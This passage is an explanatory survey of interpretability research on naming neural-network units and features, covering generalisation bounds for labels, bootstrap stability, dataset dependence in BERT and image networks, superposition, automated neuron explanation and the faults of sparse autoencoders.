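As a classifier for sadness, the word-based version had an F1 score of 0.499. This was better than the 0.297 of a standard dictionary of emotional words, but low given that the original rules matched the model almost perfectly. How much the word-based version loses is uncertain, because F1 for one emotion and accuracy for all four are different measures. Still, the words seem to capture only part of what activates the units, and a reader who took "sad" or "lost" as the meaning of these rules would often predict the wrong answer.

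## Does a name hold for inputs that were not tested?

With a threshold of 0.8, the unit from the ten pictures is active on the bus, the bicycle and the car. "Visible wheel" and "road transport" both fit exactly these three pictures, so only new pictures can separate the names. These two would:

| New picture | Visible wheel | Road transport |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelbarrow in a shed | yes | no |
| Bus seen from above | no | yes |

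If the unit's activation exceeds 0.8 for the wheelbarrow but not for the bus from above, "visible wheel" keeps its IoU of 1 and "road transport" drops to 3/5. The opposite result would favour "road transport". If both pictures activate the unit, each name scores 4/5, and the unit may respond to something broader than either.

Nelson Goodman raised a sharper version of this problem in 1946, now known as the "grue" puzzle. An object is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) treats the puzzle as an early form of a central problem in machine learning, that of explaining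 when a pattern found in one kind of data holds in another.

### Naming as learning in reverse

Yan and colleagues study the easier case, in which new inputs come from the same source as the stimulus set. They compare naming to training: a network can fit its training examples better than new ones, partly by luck, and a name can fit the stimulus set better than other inputs for the same reason. Learning theory has methods for bounding this difference in networks, and the researchers adapt them to names.

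Their bound compares a name's observed score on the stimulus set with its true score on the whole population of inputs. As their project page sets out, it requires a finite vocabulary, inputs drawn independently from that population, and a score between 0 and 1. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of inputs on which the unit and the name agree. With m names and n inputs, the following holds for every name at once with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

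|observed accuracy − true accuracy| ≤ √( ln(2m/δ) / (2n) )

The proof has three steps:

1. For a single name chosen in advance, the observed accuracy is an average of n independent yes-or-no results. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that it misses the true accuracy by r or more is at most 2e^(−2nr²).
2. Setting this chance to δ/m and solving for r gives the right-hand side of the bound.
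3. The chance that at least one of the m names misses by that much is at most the sum of the m separate chances, which is δ.

The last step matters because the naming program picks the name with the highest observed score, and that score is likely to be high partly by chance.

With 1,000 names, 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, ln(2 × 1,000/0.05) is about 10.6, so the error in each name's measured accuracy is at most √(10.6/20,000), or about 0.023. The winning name's true accuracy is at most 0.046 below that of the best name in the vocabulary, because the winner's score may be up to 0.023 too high and the best name's up to 0.023 too low.

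Enlarging the vocabulary raises the error only slightly. The error would be 0.014 for a single name, 0.030 for two million names, the size of the class hierarchy used in concept induction, and 0.037 for the 12 billion three-concept formulas that Broden allows. The number of inputs has a much larger effect, since quadrupling it halves the error.

### Rare names

IoU is less forgiving. An input that neither activates the unit nor fits the name has no effect on it, so Yan and colleagues treat IoU as accuracy on the remaining inputs. What counts is then the number of inputs in the union of the two sets, not the size of the stimulus set. (The paper's list of error rates gives this quantity as a share of the data, but its appendix makes clear that the number of inputs is meant.)

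With 1,000 names and 100 inputs in the union, the error is √(10.6/200), or about 0.23. That is larger than most IoU scores reported for hidden units and almost six times Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04. Guaranteeing an error of 0.04 or less would take about 3,300 inputs in the union.

The typical error is smaller than this, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable case, a true score near 0.5. If a single name has a true IoU of 0.05 and the union contains 100 inputs, the observed IoU will usually be within about 0.04 of the true one, so the error can still be nearly as large as the score itself.

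The researchers simulated a unit that is active on 5% of inputs, with a common name that fits 5% of inputs and a rare one that fits 0.1%. The table shows the results of their formulas for these two names, with 10,000 inputs and a vocabulary of 1,000.

| Score | Common name, true score | Common name, largest error | Rare name, true score | Rare name, largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
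| IoU | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The rare name fits only about ten of the 10,000 inputs, so its recall and AUC are almost impossible to estimate. In the simulations, both scores were much less reliable than IoU or precision for this name.

Accuracy has the smallest error in every case, but that is of little use when the score hardly depends on whether the name is right. This unit is inactive 95% of the time, so a name that fits no input would have an accuracy of 0.95. The common name, which is fairly good, scores only 0.01 higher, and the bound of 0.023 is too loose to confirm even that difference. An IoU of 0.43, by contrast, is well above zero even after subtracting its error of 0.09.

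### Which scores notice a wrong name?

Oikarinen and colleagues check for this dependence with two tests. The missing labels test removes half of the correct labels, and the extra labels test adds random labels until there are twice as many. To pass, a score must fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in each test. Only five of 18 scores passed both. The researchers ran the tests on real units in eight settings, covering image and language networks, and on simulated units that match their concept perfectly.

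Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs, and its correct name fits exactly those ten. Every score in the table then starts at 1. The middle columns show how the two tests would affect each score, and the last two show how many of the real units had their score fall.

| Score | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels | Fell, missing labels | Fell, extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
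| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 94% | 99.8% |
| F1 score | 0.67 | 0.67 | 94% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 24% | 70% |
| Precision | 0.50 | 1 | 99% | 0% |
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 46% | 99.8% |
| AUC, as INVERT uses it | 0.9998 | 0.75 | 53% | 99.99% |

(The paper swaps the names "precision" and "recall".)

Only the first three scores in the table passed. Most failures occurred because, when a name is rare, nearly all inputs are inactive and unlabelled, and a score that gives credit for these inputs hardly changes when someone alters a few labels. On simulated units active for more than 10% of inputs, every score except precision passed the extra labels test. The choice of score matters most for features of sparse autoencoders, which are meant to be active only rarely.

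The researchers also tested whether each score ranked correct names above wrong ones, using units whose meaning they knew, such as the output units of a classifier. Correlation again did best, averaging 0.88 on a scale where guessing gives about 0, compared with 0.81 for IoU and 0.67 for precision. Yan and colleagues did not derive a formula for correlation's error, but in their simulations, adding inputs reduced it at about the same rate as the errors of the other scores.

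A popular way to test a name on new inputs is to have a model generate them. One measure in *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), a naming method, divides a unit's average activation on pictures generated from its name by the unit's highest activation in the stimulus set. For the unit from the ten pictures, "bus" would score 1 if the generated buses activated it as strongly as the original bus did. If the pictures generated for "vehicle" resembled the four vehicles in the table, "vehicle" would score only 0.87, although it is the better name at a threshold of 0.5. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that such tests favour names that are too narrow because the prompt labels only the pictures made from it, so there is no record of which other inputs the name should cover. The web searches used to confirm labels from concept induction have the same limitation.

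### Resampling the stimulus set

A researcher with only one stimulus set can still estimate how easily a name would change. Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique:

1. Draw inputs at random from the stimulus set until the new set is as large as the original. The same input can come up several times, and others will be missing.
2. Run the naming method on the new set and record the name.
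3. Repeat this, for example 100 times, and count how often each name wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent name, collect names until together they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

Resampling gives a set of plausible names instead of one. For the ten pictures at a threshold of 0.5, "vehicle" would score highest in practically every run. About 35% of the resampled sets (0.9¹⁰) would not include the train, and in those "visible wheel" would tie with "vehicle". "Man-made thing" would tie in the 11% of sets that contain neither the table nor the clock.

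The researchers prove that the set is likely to contain the right name if that name is in the vocabulary and its true score exceeds every other name's by some fixed margin. The right name is left out of the final set only if it wins at most 5 of the 100 runs, which is very unlikely if each run has a good chance of finding it. Even if that chance were only one in five, the right name would win 5 or fewer of 100 independent runs only about once in 50,000 sets of runs.

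All 100 sets are resampled from the same original inputs, so if those inputs are unrepresentative, the resampled sets will usually be unrepresentative in the same way. The proof instead assumes that the runs are independent, as if each used a fresh sample from the population. Its second assumption is also hard to meet. With 1,000 names and a lead of 0.1 in IoU, the bound guarantees a 95% chance of finding the right name in a single run only if each union contains about 2,100 inputs. The IoUs of near-synonyms may differ by less than 0.1.

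The method is still informative as a practical measure of stability. The researchers applied it to three image classifiers, two of them convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Base) and one a transformer (ViT-B/16).

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection: runs won by the top name | 79% | 91% | 28% |
| CLIP-Dissect: runs won by the top name | 67% | 51% | 54% |
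| Network Dissection: names needed to cover 90% of runs | 2.1 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| CLIP-Dissect: names needed to cover 90% of runs | 3.1 | 5.9 | 5.6 |

These figures are averages over units. Network Dissection was more stable on two of the networks. The researchers suggest this may be because it uses the location of objects within a picture, but that would not explain why it was so unstable on ConvNeXt-Base. CLIP-Dissect often chose abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", though it also suggested "birding" for a unit where Network Dissection had missed that concept.

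A method can also be stable without being accurate. For example, it would be perfectly stable if it called every unit "grass". Some of the instability may be harmless. When the researchers ran CLIP-Dissect on between 100 and 50,000 images, the name of one ResNet-50 unit changed between "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", which could all describe pictures of shop signs. Another unit's names included "python", "reptiles" and "sculpture", which are harder to reconcile.

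Resampling takes little extra computing time because a program needs to calculate the activations only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base, 100 runs added about 30%.

### Where the guarantees stop

Network Dissection compares pixels, and neighbouring pixels are not independent. If one shows grass, the next probably does too. Suppose a unit and a name together cover two million pixels in 500 images. Treating the pixels as independent gives an error of 0.002, while treating each image as one observation gives 0.10. The realistic figure lies between the two, probably much closer to 0.10.

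More inputs don't help if the right name is missing, because the bound compares the chosen name only with others in the vocabulary.

Resampling also doesn't help choose between "visible wheel" and "road transport". It never adds a new picture, so the two names would tie at a threshold of 0.8 in all 100 runs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two sources of error. One is chance variation between samples, which standard statistics can measure. The other is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well but may differ by any amount on unseen data.

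Testing more pictures from the same source would at least show how much the difference between the two names matters for that source. If 10,000 randomly drawn street photographs include none that separates the names, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 photographs from that source would. The names are then practically interchangeable for street photographs. After only ten pictures, the corresponding limit is 26%. This result doesn't apply to photographs from a garden centre, where wheelbarrows are common. Similarly, the name "lung opacity" could pass every test on one hospital's X-rays and fail at another that marks its images differently.

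The theorem by Aaronson and colleagues suggests what would guarantee that a name holds for images from another source. A classifier that depends on few features of the input carries over to new data if the old and new data overlap enough on the features that matter and on those the classifier uses, even if they differ greatly in other ways. For naming, this means the stimulus set should include wheels away from roads and road vehicles without visible wheels, but it need not match the garden centre's lighting or flowers. A few well-chosen pictures may therefore be more useful than thousands more street scenes.

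### Four readings of BERT

How much a change of source matters became clear in an experiment on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, used the 768 numbers with which the model's last layer represents a whole sentence. They treated each number as a unit and looked for the ten sentences that activated it most. The examples they give for unit 221 depend entirely on where the sentences came from:

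| Source | Sentences | Examples among the most activating |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on the website Quora | 164,246 | Questions about what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | 58,645 | Events introduced by a date |
| Novels | 198,085 | People taking an object out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat |

Someone who saw only the Quora questions might have named the unit "song titles". Across these three sources and a fourth, a general sample of Wikipedia, the researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per unit.

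Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences, without knowing how each set was chosen, to test how easily people find patterns. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a unit, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets. However, both also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of the 768 numbers. The samples were small (25 sets for units and 33 for directions), but they give no sign that the units were more meaningful than arbitrary combinations.

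The researchers propose three causes:

- **Separate regions.** BERT represents sentences from different sources so differently that a simple classifier can usually tell which source a sentence came from. The most activating sentences in each source are therefore unlikely to resemble each other.
- **Similar neighbours.** Sentences with related content lie close together, so if one sentence activates a unit strongly, similar ones often do too. They share a topic even if the unit does not track that topic elsewhere.
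- **Eager annotators.** Some annotators found almost three times as many patterns per set as others.

Some directions may still have a stable meaning. For each pair of a unit and a common word, the researchers checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent as the unit's activation rose. Within a single source, this was true of 23% to 30% of pairs, but most of these trends did not hold in all four sources. Only about 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four, mostly with very general words such as "can" and "is".

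The result for random directions also shows the value of a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper recommends repeating any interpretability analysis on a network with random weights, where any concept found is a false alarm, and reports such false alarms for a randomised BERT. La Rosa and colleagues ran this kind of test when they compared their results with those from untrained networks, which exposed their default labels.

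### Two collections of labelled pictures

Image networks have a similar problem. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied Network Dissection twice to the same ResNet-18 scene classifier, once with labelled pictures from the ADE20K dataset and once with labelled pictures from the Pascal dataset. The table shows five of the 123 units they compared.

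| Unit | Name from ADE20K | IoU | Name from Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.08 | potted plant | 0.19 |
| 435 | runway | 0.07 | airplane | 0.19 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.07 | horse | 0.17 |
| 257 | tent | 0.04 | bus | 0.28 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.19 | TV | 0.09 |

The names were very different for 60 of the units according to the main text, or 69 according to the appendix. By either count, about half of the names did not hold after the change, although all of them had passed the usual IoU cut-off.

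The units might simply respond to several things, such as pool tables and horses. The researchers doubt this, because only 7 of the 69 units had an IoU above 0.04 for both names. This check is weaker than it looks, because a unit can't reach a high IoU for a rare concept, and some concepts are far rarer in one collection than in the other. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20K's.

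The experiment also changed the vocabulary and the pictures at the same time, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The distinction matters little to someone who reads the names, because each labelled collection comes with its own vocabulary.

Directions were no more stable than units. For each of 32 concepts, the researchers trained one classifier on each collection to recognise the concept from the network's activations, then compared the directions the two classifiers found. The average cosine similarity was below 0.1, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. Most of the classifiers still worked well on their own collection.

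Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a stimulus set that resembles the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they suggest retraining only the final layer on pictures from one collection to reproduce the network's original predictions. When they did this, they recovered 75.7% of the predictions for ADE20K and 63.7% for Pascal, so ADE20K seems closer to the training data, though still not very close.

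### New wordings and other languages

Most recent work of this kind is on the features of sparse autoencoders in language models. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested whether a feature is active on new texts similar to those that already activate it. They gave a language model 15 activating examples for each feature, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many of these activated the feature. They did not give the language model a name for the feature, so a bad name could not explain why a text failed to activate it.

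Of 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, that had scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, most were active on more than half of the new texts. But 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer, and 23 of those on a fifth or fewer. When a text failed to activate its feature, human judges still called it "indistinguishable" from the original examples in 79% of cases, almost as often as for texts that did activate the feature (83%). A few features are therefore narrower than the pattern people see in their examples. The share could be higher among the features left out of the study, about four fifths of the sample, which included the rarest. Larger autoencoders, which split activations into more features, did worse on average.

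*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) warns that a feature which correctly stays inactive on unfamiliar inputs may also miss many instances of its concept. Testing only for false alarms would make such a feature look reliable.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) looked for units in Gemma 3 4B that predict when the model makes up an answer. Simple classifiers selected such units on three collections of questions. No unit was selected on all three, but each classifier kept some predictive power on the other two collections. The lack of overlap makes "hallucination neuron" a doubtful name for any one of these units. It does not prove that the units behave differently on each collection, because if several units carry much the same information, a classifier may pick one of them almost arbitrarily.

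Translation allows a stricter test, because it changes the form of a sentence but not its meaning. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other without loss. Karne selected features of Gemma 3 27B that had published labels describing content, such as "political leaders", and were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. The table shows how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

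| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

English and Russian have an advantage because Karne used them to select the features. The two Serbian columns are a fair comparison, and the difference between them grows from almost nothing in layer 16 to nine percentage points in layer 53. The meaning and wording are identical in both scripts, so they cannot explain the difference. Karne suspects the model saw much less Serbian in Cyrillic than in Latin script during training. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

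## Does one unit stand for one concept?

When Ramaswamy and colleagues switched to a different set of labelled pictures, about half of the units they compared got a very different name. A better set of pictures might show which name is right for some of these units. Others may have no single right name because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Mu and Andreas counted 31% of their units as polysemantic, and La Rosa and colleagues, who included weaker activations, found about 85%.

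### Concepts as patterns

Connectionism is the programme of modelling the mind with networks of simple units. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) rejected the "conceptual unit hypothesis", which holds that a unit means roughly what a word means. He held that a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and that each unit takes part in many such patterns.

Smolensky argued that the meanings in a network have to be complicated because its units' operations are so simple. A conventional AI program can give its symbols simple meanings because it performs complicated operations on them. A unit only adds up weighted inputs and passes the total through a curve. If each unit meant a word, the weights could express only how strongly words are associated, and Smolensky thought a network could never answer questions or judge grammar from associations alone. One of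 his examples is a network that forms the past tense of English verbs. It represents "go" as a large pattern over features of speech sounds, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

On this view, any account of a network in everyday concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise. Smolensky said he was formulating the position, not defending it, and expected a substantial test to take at least a decade. The argument seems weaker for networks with dozens of layers, because many simple operations in a row can add up to a complicated one, as they do in a computer chip.

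Patterns can also represent more concepts with the same number of units. If each of the six person units in Hinton's family-tree network had stood for one person, they could have represented only six of the 24 people. Six on-off units can form 64 patterns, which is enough to give each person a different one.

The case for single units came mainly from image networks. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) reported that a network trained to recognise scenes, without object labels, had units that detected objects. The paper describes objects as a distributed code for scenes, because different kinds of scene share the same objects. The same set of units can therefore represent lamps with a single unit and bedrooms with a combination of units.

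### Rotating a layer

If almost any weighted combination of a layer's units looked like a concept detector, single units would deserve no special attention. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 units in the fifth layer of a scene-trained AlexNet with 256 random combinations of them. They made the combinations with a rotation, which turns the activation space without stretching it.

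For example, if we rotate the activations of two units by 45 degrees, new unit 1 is the sum of the old activations divided by √2, and new unit 2 is old unit 2 minus old unit 1, also divided by √2.

| Picture | Old unit 1 | Old unit 2 | New unit 1 | New unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Grass | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

New unit 1 responds equally to wheels and grass, so it has no good name. But the rotation loses no information. The next layer can recover old unit 1 by subtracting new unit 2 from new unit 1 and dividing by √2. With this adjustment, the network gives exactly the same outputs as before.

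In AlexNet, the full rotation reduced the number of different names by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it by less. The original units were therefore much easier to name than random combinations of them, though the network could have classified scenes equally well with either.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the activation function, which works on each unit separately. A rotation after this step does no harm, as in Bau and colleagues' test, but one before it usually cannot be undone. Suppose the units' totals are (1, −1) for one input and (2, −2) for another. The rectified linear function turns them into (1, 0) and (2, 0), which are still different. If the 45-degree rotation comes first, both inputs end up as (0, 0), and no later adjustment can separate them. For rectified linear units,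 the only harmless changes are reordering the units and multiplying their activations by positive numbers, so the function ties the computation to individual units.

The researchers repeated the rotation test on three image networks. In an ordinary ResNet-50, rotation again reduced the number of units with names. When they trained a version without the rectified linear function at the end of each block of layers, rotation made no difference. In a ConvNeXt network, which also has no activation function there, rotation increased the number. The lack of an activation function may partly explain why random directions in BERT looked as meaningful as its units, since the values that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied also come from a point in the network without one.

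Godfrey and colleagues also joined the early layers of one small image network to the later layers of another, which had started from different random weights. When the connection could only reorder and rescale units, accuracy fell by less than about ten percentage points for most choices of layer. When the connection could mix units, accuracy barely fell. So the two networks' units largely correspond, but some of what the networks share is in combinations of units.

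Random combinations of units are also a weak baseline, since units can be easier to interpret than random combinations but harder to interpret than well-chosen ones. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the units of an AlexNet trained on objects with its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Explanations based on the components were more complete and easier to understand.

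### Misses and false alarms

A unit that is easy to name may still be a poor detector. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined units in AlexNet using 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly. They started from the standard in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, which counts a unit as an object detector if the same thing appears in more than 75% of the 60 images that activate it most.

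One unit passed easily, with Monarch butterflies in 59 of its top 60 images. But the collection contained 1,241 Monarchs, so 95% of them fell below this cut, and 72 did not activate the unit at all. The researchers then lowered the cut to the level that best balanced misses against false alarms. According to the paper, over 99% of the images above it were not Monarchs. (The other figures imply slightly less, at most about 98.7%.)

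Both results sound worse than they are. The first cut kept only 60 images, so even a perfect detector would have missed 95% of the Monarchs. At the second cut, the high share of false alarms is due in large part to how rare Monarchs are. Suppose the unit caught 92% of Monarchs and let through 10% of the other images, which would fit its reported score. Its detections would then include about 1,140 Monarchs and 72,000 other images, so only 1.6% would be right. At the same rates, 90% of detections would be right in a collection with equal numbers of Monarchs and other images.

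Another of their measures avoids both problems. It is the share of a class's images that activate a unit more strongly than every image from other classes. The highest share for any unit they examined was 8%, again for Monarchs. A single odd image from another class can greatly lower this share, but the researchers found a similar pattern when they allowed 5% false alarms.

Gale and colleagues also looked at the units that Network Dissection had rated highest for "bus" in three networks. None came near the 75% standard, and one had no bus among its top 60 images. The comparison is not quite fair, because Network Dissection scores regions of a picture, while Gale and colleagues used one label per photograph. A bus in the background of a photograph labeled as something else would count as a false alarm.

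Finally, they showed people images that a program had generated to activate each unit as strongly as possible. At least 80% of viewers saw a common object for 59% of the output units, but for only 4% of units in the fifth layer and 3% in the layer above. Viewers had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so units without a common object could still have been named after one of these.

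Gale and colleagues conclude that such units respond to an unknown feature weakly correlated with an object. They contrast these units with those in small recurrent networks, where Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues had found perfect detectors for single letters or words. Those detectors appeared only when a network had to store several words at once. If each word were a pattern over shared units, several patterns would blend, and the network could no longer recover the individual words. Such blends are less of a problem for a network that classifies one image at a time.

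### Three concepts in two units

A layer can represent more concepts than it has units if the concepts rarely occur together. For example, two units can represent wheels, grass and faces as three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. For each concept, the activation of unit 1 is the cosine of its arrow's angle, and the activation of unit 2 is the sine.

| Concept present | Angle | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
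|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| Grass | 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Face | 240° | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Someone who looks at the highest activations will call unit 1 "wheel" and unit 2 "grass". The face has no unit of its own and appears only as a strong negative value, mostly in unit 2.

The next layer can still detect a face by computing −0.5 × unit 1 − 0.87 × unit 2. The result is 1 for a face and −0.5 for a wheel or grass, and a rectified linear unit turns the negative values into 0. Similar sums detect the other two concepts.

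The scheme fails when a picture contains more than one of the concepts. A wheel on grass gives the activations (0.5, 0.87), and the detectors for wheel and grass then show only 0.5 each. If all three concepts are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0), the same as for a picture with none of them. Among pictures with at least one of the concepts, about 1% contain more than one if each concept occurs independently in 1% of all pictures, and 57% do if each occurs independently in half.

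This arrangement is called superposition. Anthropic's researchers start from two hypotheses in their article on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, published in the company's online journal, Transformer Circuits Thread. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network can have more such directions than dimensions. A layer with thousands of units can have a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other, so the interference between any two can be much smaller than in the example.

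Polysemantic units can occur without superposition. The rotated units for wheels and grass were polysemantic, even though there were only two concepts for two units. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists this case and two others: concepts that do not correspond to directions, and combinations that a network represents without having separate features for their parts.

The example also requires negative activations, which rectified linear units don't have. Two rectified linear units could represent a face by both being moderately active. Both would then be polysemantic, and their activations for a face would be the same as for a faint wheel on faint grass.

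### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block. Attention moves information between tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The MLP block is a small network that processes each token separately, and researchers usually call its hidden units the model's "neurons".

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI tried to name these units automatically, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to describe the 307,200 MLP units of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019:

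1. GPT-4 received texts that strongly activated a unit, with the activation for every token, and wrote a short explanation.
2. In a separate run, GPT-4 received only the explanation and predicted the unit's activation for each token of other texts.
3. The score was the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Here is an invented example for the explanation "vehicles":

| | The | old | bus | lost | its | wheels |
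|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The correlation between the predicted and real activations is 0.70, so the predictions account for about half of the variation in the real ones, although the unit responds more to "wheels" than to "bus". Only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's units scored above 0.7 on a mixture of strongly activating and random texts, and about 0.2% did on random texts alone. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, confirms in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the 1.7% figure came from the project's "most generous measure".

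A unit may score low because it has no short description, because GPT-4 missed a good one, or because GPT-4 predicted badly from a correct one. Many researchers nevertheless took low scores as a reason to stop naming units. An Anthropic study from the same year supported that conclusion. Cammarata recounts that the median unit in the study's small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

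### Learned features

If superposition hides concepts, researchers can either build networks without it or try to recover the hidden directions. Anthropic's 2023 article in Transformer Circuits Thread discusses both options and pursues the second, with a sparse autoencoder. This is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's list of activations x as a longer list of feature activations f, most of which are 0. It then reconstructs x from them:

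f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

ReLU is the rectified linear function, W, b and c are learned numbers, and each d is the direction of one feature. Training commonly minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature activations. The penalty favours explanations with few active features. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for instance, used autoencoders with about 100 features active at a time in each layer of the small model Gemma 2 2B.

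In the example with wheels, grass and faces, an autoencoder with three features could give each concept its own feature. If its directions match the three arrows and b and c are 0, a face gives the feature activations (0, 0, 1). A wheel on grass gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). From these activations the autoencoder reconstructs (0.25, 0.43) instead of (0.5, 0.87), which leaves an error that the features don't explain.

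To name a feature, as with any other direction, someone still has to choose a stimulus set, a threshold and a vocabulary. If the activations for the ten pictures had come from a feature, the best name would change with the threshold just as it did for the unit. Zero is a more natural threshold for features than for most units because features are usually inactive, but an input that activates a feature weakly may still fit its name badly. The autoencoder also adds choices, such as the number of features and the size of the penalty, and it doesn't guarantee one concept per feature. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) therefore allows several descriptions for the same feature.

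### Faults of learned features

The penalty that makes features sparse can also make them misleading. Suppose "vehicle" and "bus" are directions at right angles, each of length 1, and the activations for a bus are the sum of the two. There are two perfect ways to reconstruct them:

- A vehicle feature and a bus feature are both active at 1, for a penalty of 2.
- A single feature points halfway between the two directions and is active at √2, for a penalty of about 1.41.

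Training favours a bus feature that also represents "vehicle", because using it alone gives a lower loss than activating separate bus and vehicle features. The vehicle feature then stays inactive for buses, although it works for cars and trains. This is called feature absorption. Someone who looks at the inputs that activate the vehicle feature will see only vehicles and won't notice that buses are missing.

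David Chanin and colleagues described feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using features for the first letter of a word. One feature seemed to respond to words that begin with S, but it was inactive on "short", for which the autoencoder had a separate feature. Feature splitting is a related problem, in which a larger autoencoder replaces one general feature with several narrower ones.

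The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its random starting weights. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, but with different starting weights. With about 131,000 features per autoencoder, only around 30% of the features appeared in both. The others may still be meaningful, since each autoencoder may find a different selection from a larger number of real patterns. But it is hard to regard any one autoencoder's features as the network's own set of concepts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also includes sparse autoencoders among the methods that can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

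Simple methods often do better than sparse autoencoders in practice. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise concepts from either autoencoder features or the model's activations. They chose conditions in which features might help, such as few examples or wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage. In *AxBench* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared methods for detecting a concept and for making a model write about it. Prompting was better than sparse autoencoders at changing what the model wrote, and a simple difference between average activations was better at detection. Both studies start from concepts already specified, so they don't measure how well autoencoders find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

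### The return to units

These problems have renewed interest in single units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared how many units and how many features are needed to explain how a model chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They kept the units that seemed to matter most and set the others to their average activations. About 200 MLP units preserved almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the correct verb, counting a unit once for each token position where it was needed. Roughly the same number of features was needed.

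Units looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the output of the MLP block, which mixes the activations of different units. Explanations based on these outputs were about 100 times as large. This fits Godfrey and colleagues' finding that single units are special only next to an activation function. A better method for estimating each unit's importance removed the rest of the difference. The evidence is narrow because the comparison used four simple types of sentence.

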